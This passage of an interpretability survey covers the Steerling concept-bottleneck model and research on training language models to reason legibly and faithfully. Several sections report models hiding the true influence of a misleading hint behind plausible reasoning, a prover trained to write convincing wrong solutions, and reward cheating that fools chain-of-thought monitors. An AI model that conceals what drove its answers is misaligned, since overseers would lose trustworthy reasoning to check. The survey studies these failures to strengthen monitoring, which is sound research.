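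In another trial on the 1.5-billion-weight model, giving the unlabelled concepts a larger, unrestricted set of directions raised the contribution from about 0.80 to about 0.90 without changing the alignment of the labelled concepts. This suggests that the unlabelled concepts matter a good deal. The contribution can also be misleading because its formula uses absolute values. If the labelled part adds 5, the unlabelled part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the two parts cancel and the final score equals the residual.

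The alignment figure is more useful because it covers only the labelled concepts. On the scale that Mistral used, a 4 means that most of the tokens fit the name and a few do not. But Mistral also tagged the passages and named the concepts, so its ratings may reflect its own earlier judgements about what belongs together. The rating also covers only the words that a concept promotes, not when the model activates the concept or what other information the strength of its activation carries. A "sports" unit that also carried information about gender could still score 5. The independence loss would not detect this either, since it compares the labelled part only with other parts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes the related point that, in concept-based models generally, a loss encourages the units to mean what their labels say but the architecture does not guarantee it.

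Steerling is a soft bottleneck, and Guide Labs acknowledges that the language loss can push extra information into the concept strengths when the model uses its own predictions. In the last stage of training, the company phased out teacher forcing completely so that the model would learn to work without correct labels. A model that writes new text needs this, but the change removed a safeguard against leakage. In smaller bottlenecks, rounding every strength to the model's own yes or no exposed leakage. The same test would show how much Steerling now depends on the information carried by values between yes and no.

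Even a perfect set of concepts at this point in the model would explain only the last step. Thirty-two transformer layers produce h, and the module does not break down what they compute. If Steerling adds 27 and 64, the module might show that a concept for arithmetic raised the score of "91", but it could not show how the model added the numbers. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit, writing that its guarantee covers specified questions about an output, not every neuron and attention head.

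### Why the residual stayed

Guide Labs tried training the 1.5-billion-weight model without the residual, so that everything had to pass through the concepts. This made the concept contribution 1.0 by construction, but the model predicted text clearly worse from the start of training and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings, its accuracy levelled off at about 31 per cent instead of 36. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so removing the residual cut the model's advantage over guessing by nearly half. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual.

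A good share of the small model's ability therefore depended on the unreadable part. Espinosa Zarlenga faced the same trade-off with his bottleneck model for birds. Even a small residual can greatly affect the quality of the predictions.

It is harder to measure how much the whole design reduces performance. Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. Each of the six used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, so the gap may reflect Steerling's shorter training as much as its concept module. Guide Labs made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the module at several computing budgets. It concluded that the module reduces performance slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. But the module contained almost nine tenths of the weights in the smallest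 models, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling, so the smallest pairs are a poor guide to larger models.

Based on the same experiments, the company reported that models become more interpretable as they grow. Concept contribution and alignment rose with computing power, although individual models varied widely around the trend. Steerling itself scored slightly below the predicted values on both measures, with a contribution of 0.876 rather than 0.919 and an alignment of 3.77 rather than 3.87.

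### Concepts that would not switch on

Guide Labs reports problems in its main training run, which covered 1.2 trillion tokens. For about two thirds of the run, the labelled and unlabelled parts stayed nearly independent. Then the independence loss rose sharply, meaning the two groups of concepts had begun to carry the same information. By then the model was relying more on its own predicted concepts, and the training schedule was hiding more than half of the tokens, which left little context. The company had not seen this in its small trials. Hiding so many tokens also damaged the model's general knowledge, and its score on one broad test fell by about a quarter from its peak.

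Steering also failed for some concepts. To steer Steerling towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the activations in a series of transformer layers, starting well before the module. In a test of 72 randomly chosen concepts, about a third never became active in the module, however much of the direction Guide Labs added, even though the model was designed around these directions. The module detects a concept with one set of weights and adds its direction with another, and training had never required the first set to respond to the second. Garg and colleagues draw the same distinction between adding a concept and detecting it.

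Guide Labs addressed these problems in a shorter second stage, called mid-training, which used another 150 billion tokens. It hid fewer tokens, dropped more of the residual and added a penalty on correlation between the labelled part and the residual. It also used four short phases to teach the model to respond to steering, injecting a concept's direction and rewarding the model for activating that concept in the module and for favouring words typical of it.

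The general-knowledge score recovered from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent. The independence loss fell by 19 per cent, from 1.91 to 1.55, still well above its level for most of the main run. Concept contribution rose only from 0.851 to 0.876, and alignment from 3.73 to 3.77. The table shows the steering results. Mistral gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The last column combines the averages of these scores using a formula that penalizes a low score on either.

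| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After the main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After the main run, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Mid-training brought steering up to the level the earlier model had reached with a description in the prompt. These averages don't show how many of the silent concepts now respond. The steering phases did not account for all of the gain. In a shorter trial, a model mid-trained without them scored 1.21 for concept, and adding them raised this only to 1.24. They mainly improved quality, which rose from 0.99 to 1.14.

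Suppressing concepts caused a problem much like the one with cyan. A concept's direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it does the reverse. When Guide Labs subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely, as intended. But "problem" and "breakpoints", which have nothing to do with publishing, became more likely because they lay towards the other end of the direction. The company now subtracts the direction only from tokens whose scores it raises. This fixes the output, but the direction's name still describes only one end of it.

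### Tests by other researchers

*The Standard Interpretable Model* also reports an experiment that suppressed or injected groups of related concepts in Steerling and measured the probability of the tokens associated with each group. Suppression brought this probability close to zero, and injection raised it to about the level of an ordinary concept bottleneck. Steerling showed the sharpest contrast of the models compared.

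The result makes it hard to argue that the concepts have no causal effect, but its implications for explanations are less clear. In the other models, the researchers changed the concept strengths themselves, which are the quantities given in an explanation, whereas in Steerling they injected directions into early layers of the transformer. A model can respond strongly to an injected direction yet make little use of it when processing ordinary text, particularly if its developers have trained it to respond.

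A medical test did change the strengths in the module, but this spoiled more answers than it corrected. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling descriptions of patients and checked whether it identified those who needed urgent care. Of the 132 urgent cases that a physician had written, it identified 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose strengths differed most between similar cases it had identified and missed, and set them to various values. The best setting was zero, which corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, and the difference between switching off the chosen concepts and random ones was not statistically significant.

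If the chosen concepts had controlled the model's judgement of danger, changing them should have had a more specific effect than changing random ones. But the result has other possible explanations. Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts by their statistics, not their names, so those concepts may have had little to do with danger. Only about 8 per cent of the concepts in the library, which they describe as medical, fall under medicine. The model's answers also seem to have been fragile, since even the random changes reversed 55 of 132. The test is stronger evidence that editing a few concepts won't repair a model's errors than that the concepts play no role.

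### The case for a fixed list

In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Guide Labs' chief executive, Adebayo (2024), supports the company's approach by arguing that work on finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. The technical version of the argument repeats the sceptical point that a model can be decomposed in many equally good ways, and adds that two equally accurate models may work differently inside. Fixing the list of concepts before training removes some of this arbitrariness. Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds share only some of their units, while two training runs of Steerling would share the same 33,732 labels and the same rule for splitting each score.

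Only the labels would be certain to match across runs. The unit called "Fire behavior and resistance" could respond to different passages in each run, or leak different information, and the company's argument gives no reason to expect otherwise. Training smaller models related to Steerling with several seeds and comparing their units label by label would show how much the fixed list determines what each unit learns.

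The argument also doesn't cover the unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones by three to one. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names these after training by looking at the tokens that each one promotes. The company found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken text encoding. The unlabelled concepts' coherence scores, calculated from the model itself, centred around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones. But the company is doing here what it criticises in others, since the reconstruction loss allows many possible sets of unlabelled concepts.

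Soon after the release, a forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raised the opposite worry, that a loss tying units to labels could make the model look interpretable while the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have some effect, because the labels changed the directions that the model learned, and injecting those directions changes what it writes. But the effect may be very small. The output layer receives h whatever the module computes, and the published contribution figure would look the same if the labelled concepts had very little influence on the output.

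Guide Labs could find out without any new training by reporting the labelled and unlabelled contributions separately. It could also train one of its smaller models on shuffled labels, as Park did with image bottlenecks. If the combined contribution stayed near its usual value, that figure would depend little on what the labels mean. Any fall in the labelled part alone would show how much the real labels had contributed.

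## Training models to reason in readable language

Steerling's concept module splits only the last step before each token into concepts. A chain of thought can cover more of the steps that lead to an answer, because the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Developers can train a model to write these steps in language people can follow, which gives the model a vocabulary. The model may compute with that vocabulary or only use it to write out the steps.

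### Three properties of a chain of thought

A chain of thought is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is monitorable if it lets a reader predict the model's behaviour or detect something about it, such as the influence of a misleading hint.

A model's written reasoning can be easy to read without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a medical question. A 15-year-old who takes sertraline and haloperidol develops rigid muscles and a fever after surgery. The right answer is dantrolene, but the researchers added a sentence claiming that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. This sentence led two versions of the model Qwen3-8B to answer "cyproheptadine". The original version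 gave the sentence as its reason. The other version, which the researchers had trained to reason briefly, wrote a clinical argument for the drug that was easy to follow but didn't mention the added sentence.

Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. If a reader only wants to know whether the hint mattered, a text that mentions the hint is enough, even if it leaves out most of the computation.

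### Imitating people

The simplest way to get readable reasoning from a model is to train it to imitate readable examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes why the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between set markers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

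For the next model, R1, DeepSeek collected solutions from R1-Zero that were correct and reasonably readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. A language model also translated the reasoning into the language of the question. DeepSeek then trained its base model to imitate these texts before starting reinforcement learning.

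R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more engaging. It warns that the style may also lead users to trust the model more than they should, because the vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's use of "I" is therefore poor evidence about how the model works.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a later account of the same work in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They report that the model scored only 59.0 per cent on AIME after the imitation stage, which they attribute to the small number of examples. R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent, but it had been through long reinforcement learning that this version had not yet had, so the gap doesn't show how much a human style reduced accuracy. The finished R1 reached 79.8 per cent on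 AIME, but on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8 per cent, compared with 88.1 for R1-Zero. Readable reasoning may have lowered the olympiad score, although the two models' training differed in other ways too.

### A reward for staying in one language

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also gave R1 a language-consistency reward:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

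Because people prefer reasoning in one language, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the right language. If 900 of 1,000 words were, the reward was 0.9, which was added to the model's other rewards. To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with 7 billion weights, once with the reward and once without. Language mixing increased throughout training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward scored about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

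The formula only counts words, so a false account of the model's reasoning earns the full reward if it is in the right language. A model can earn the reward either by doing its written work in one language or by leaving out whatever it would have written in the other, and the accuracy scores don't show which happened.

### Whether the mixed passages do any work

If mixed-language passages contribute to the answer, forcing a model to write in one language should make it less accurate. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained with rewards for correct answers. That model mixed languages in 77.4 per cent of its solutions to mathematics problems written in Chinese. A related model trained on human examples and preferences did so in 8.8 per cent.

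Li and colleagues blocked every English word while the model was answering in Chinese. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. The researchers suggest that the model had seen many such problems in Chinese and that switching to English did not help. They also trained a probe to predict whether a switch would help. Using it to guide the model's switches raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points.

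Some switches between Chinese and English have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, whereas its Chinese equivalents take two tokens and are more ambiguous. Li and colleagues found that language mixing increased in a smaller model during reinforcement learning. Mixed solutions were also correct more often than single-language solutions to the same problems, so training on correct answers reinforced the mixing.

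Two other studies give weaker evidence. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder problems but usually give the final answer in the language of the question. *x1* (2026) found larger gains in accuracy on problems where its model mixed languages more than before, but this is only a correlation.

The 5.6-point loss probably overstates how much the model needs both languages, because it had not been trained to reason in only one. DeepSeek's small model was trained to keep to one language, and its mathematics scores hardly changed. The models and tests were different, but together the results suggest that mixing languages helps a model reason somewhat, and that a model can learn to get most of that benefit using one language.

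### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training for correct answers can make a model's text harder to follow than a mixture of English and Chinese, which a bilingual reader can still understand. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for solving grade-school mathematics problems. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible, though still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The correct answers don't show whether the unintelligible passages contributed anything, and researchers would have to remove or replace those passages to find out.

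To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it tries to write incorrect ones that do.

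The prover's reward depends on s, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem and role. If s is positive, the reward is s when the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −s when it doesn't. If s is zero or less, the reward is −1. A helpful solution with s = 0.8 gets 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The next verifier learns to catch subtler mistakes from the sneaky solutions, so the helpful prover has to write arguments that pass closer checking.

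By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the original's. But its accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by using two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, while their version of Kirchner and colleagues' method reached 22.3 per cent. They did not test how legible the solutions were to people.

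Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" if its answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. A translator could therefore replace every step of the solution and still count as faithful. This would matter for the medical question, where a translator could write a plausible clinical argument for an answer that came from the hint, but it hardly matters for a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how it was found. Kirchner and colleagues likewise write that legibility lets a reader check a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

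### Reasoning that other models can finish

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, tried to train for faithfulness itself. Their method, REMUL, starts with a model called the speaker, which writes a chain of thought and an answer. The researchers cut the chain off after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its length. Three other models, the listeners, continue from each cut and give their own answers. The speaker's reward is the number of listener answers that match its own:

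reward = Σ (over listeners) Σ (over cuts) [listener's answer = speaker's answer]

The bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, so the highest possible reward is 9. The speaker earns it for agreement even when its answer is wrong.

The listener reward alone made the speaker less accurate, so REMUL adds a second stage that trains the speaker for correctness using only the words of the final answer. Combining the listener reward with a reward for correctness had lowered both accuracy and how often the speaker cited hints as reasons.

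The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested it on four other sets of problems. They measured faithfulness in three ways. The first is how often the model acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. The second, early answering, cuts the reasoning short, and the score is higher when the model needs more of the reasoning to answer correctly. The third inserts mistakes into the reasoning, and the score is higher when the mistakes do more damage to the answer. Another language model rated legibility. The table shows averages over the four sets.

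| Training | Accuracy | Credits the hint | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 | 91.1 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 | 94.7 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 | 94.1 |
| Crediting hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 | – |

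The listener reward improved all three measures of faithfulness and raised legibility by 1.5 points. Training only for correct answers lowered all four measures. The differences are small but consistent across measures.

A speaker could cheat by stating its answer in the first few lines for the listeners to copy. If the speaker had mainly learned to do this, it would have needed less of its reasoning to answer correctly, and the early-answering score would have fallen, but the score rose. When the listeners were three copies of the speaker, most of the gain in crediting hints disappeared, perhaps because copies share habits that other readers lack.

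Rewarding a visible sign of faithfulness may not make a model's reasoning more faithful. The model trained only to credit hints did so far more often than any other version, but it needed less of its reasoning to answer and was less affected by mistakes in it.

None of these studies directly tested the reverse, whether training for legibility makes reasoning more faithful. Sivakumaran and colleagues compared no versions that had been rewarded for their legibility ratings. DeepSeek rewarded consistent language but reported the effect on accuracy rather than faithfulness, and Kirchner and colleagues measured how well people could check solutions. The listener reward comes closest, since text that other models can continue to the same conclusion is legible to them in a demanding sense. Its success suggests that faithfulness may improve when readers have to use the reasoning, but not that rewarding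 clear prose or a single language would have the same effect.

Ordinary reward models may not supply this stronger pressure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the scores reward models gave to chains of thought with how useful those chains were to another model. On 1,761 problems that all twelve reasoning models had solved, the correlation between score and usefulness for individual chains of thought was close to zero.

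### Pressure to be brief

Long reasoning costs money and time, so developers also train models to shorten it. A shorter text might leave out the steps that matter. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with three methods:

- **ThinkPrune** cuts every response off at a fixed length and rewards the model if what remains contains the correct answer.
- **L1** puts a target length in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the distance from the target.
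- **Group length penalty** compares responses to the same problem. The shortest correct one earns a bonus, the longest pays a penalty, and wrong answers never earn a bonus for being short.

They used L1 with three different targets, which made five versions of each model and 15 in all.

To measure faithfulness, they asked other language models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, with and without its chain of thought. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is

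(a with reasoning − a without) / (1 − a without)

For example, if the reasoning raises correct predictions from 70 to 80 per cent, the score is the 10-point gain divided by the 30 points available, or about 33 per cent. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. L1 shortened Olmo's reasoning by about 70 per cent, and Olmo's score fell from 38.4 to about 21 per cent. But the group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 per cent and raised its score from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42 per cent without lowering its score.

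Most of the losses came from models that had become less consistent and gave different answers when asked the same question again. The original Olmo, for instance, judged whether patients had diabetes almost entirely by their glucose level, and its explanations named glucose as the main factor. After training with a medium L1 target, its explanations still named glucose, but it answered "yes" for about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent.

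This score measures how well a reader can predict the model, which is closer to monitorability as defined above. If a model answers partly at random, its chain of thought might still reflect what produced each answer, but no text could make the next answer predictable. The fall in the score is a problem for anyone who relies on the explanations, but it doesn't show that shorter reasoning is more often untrue. The reasoning did become less informative when changing the question changed the model's answer. In those cases it had already misled the predictors slightly before training, and after training it lowered their accuracy by a further 3 to 8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 versions.

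Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability by having another model read the chain of thought and judge whether something had influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed influences and false alarms. When the influence was a user's opinions, no trained version scored more than 0.08 below its original model. Misleading hints in medical questions were harder to detect after heavy compression. With the shortest L1 target, the score fell by more than 0.2 in all three models; in Qwen3-4B, for example, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The size of the drop tracked how much training had shortened the reasoning, rather than its final length.

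The heavily compressed models concealed the hint in different ways. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the hint in 40 per cent of the responses that followed it, up from 6. Responses in which Qwen3-4B mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument rose from 11 to 37 per cent. The training had not penalized either model for mentioning a hint. Training that does penalize certain content in a chain of thought can change the text without changing the model's behaviour.

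### When the written steps carry the computation

Defenders of readable reasoning can reply that on hard problems the text is part of the computation. A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation may have to pass through the words the model writes. If so, training that shapes the words also shapes the calculation, and so helps form the model's concepts.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual reasoning steps matter. They stopped a model at a given step, had it finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's "advantage" is the share of runs that reach that answer after the step minus the share before it. In one geometry problem, two steps look like routine checking. In the first, the model considered whether it had misread the set-up, and the share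 didn't change. In the second, it considered whether it had misplaced point A and found a sign error, and the share rose from about 52 to 94 per cent, an advantage of about 0.42.

In support of the reply, Du and colleagues found that solutions to difficult competition problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the share by more than 0.1. Solutions to easier problems contained such a step less often. The reply is weaker when something else determines the answer. When a small Qwen model judged everyday moral conflicts, 58 per cent of its responses contained an important step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15 per cent did.

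They also found that letting the small model think at length helped mainly by raising the share of responses in which success was likely from the first step onward, from 24 to 61 per cent. Their conclusion that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins goes too far, because each of the 50 attempts includes new written reasoning. A high share of successful attempts at the start shows that the model can reliably reach the answer by writing out its reasoning, and it may still need to write it out. For the same reason, a calculation that the model would make in every attempt can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero.

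A better test of formation compares models with and without the training pressure. In Sivakumaran and colleagues' experiment, mistakes in the reasoning harmed the answers more after training with the listener reward, so the answers depended more on the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar change. Standard reinforcement learning could raise a model's reward while its written reasoning revealed little about the shortcuts it used. Changing the structure of training made the effect of those shortcuts depend more on the written reasoning. These results are evidence of formation, though the effect of the listener reward was modest.

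Reading the reasoning steps may not reveal which ones matter, even when some do. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best model reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached about half of the possible score on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent on solutions with right answers.

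A reasoning step can also affect the answer through something other than its ordinary meaning, as when a "striped" score of 0.91 identifies a tiger. Researchers could check for this by paraphrasing each step before the model continues, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with a verbalizer's explanations. If the answers stayed the same under paraphrase but changed when a step's meaning changed, the model would be using the steps' ordinary meaning.
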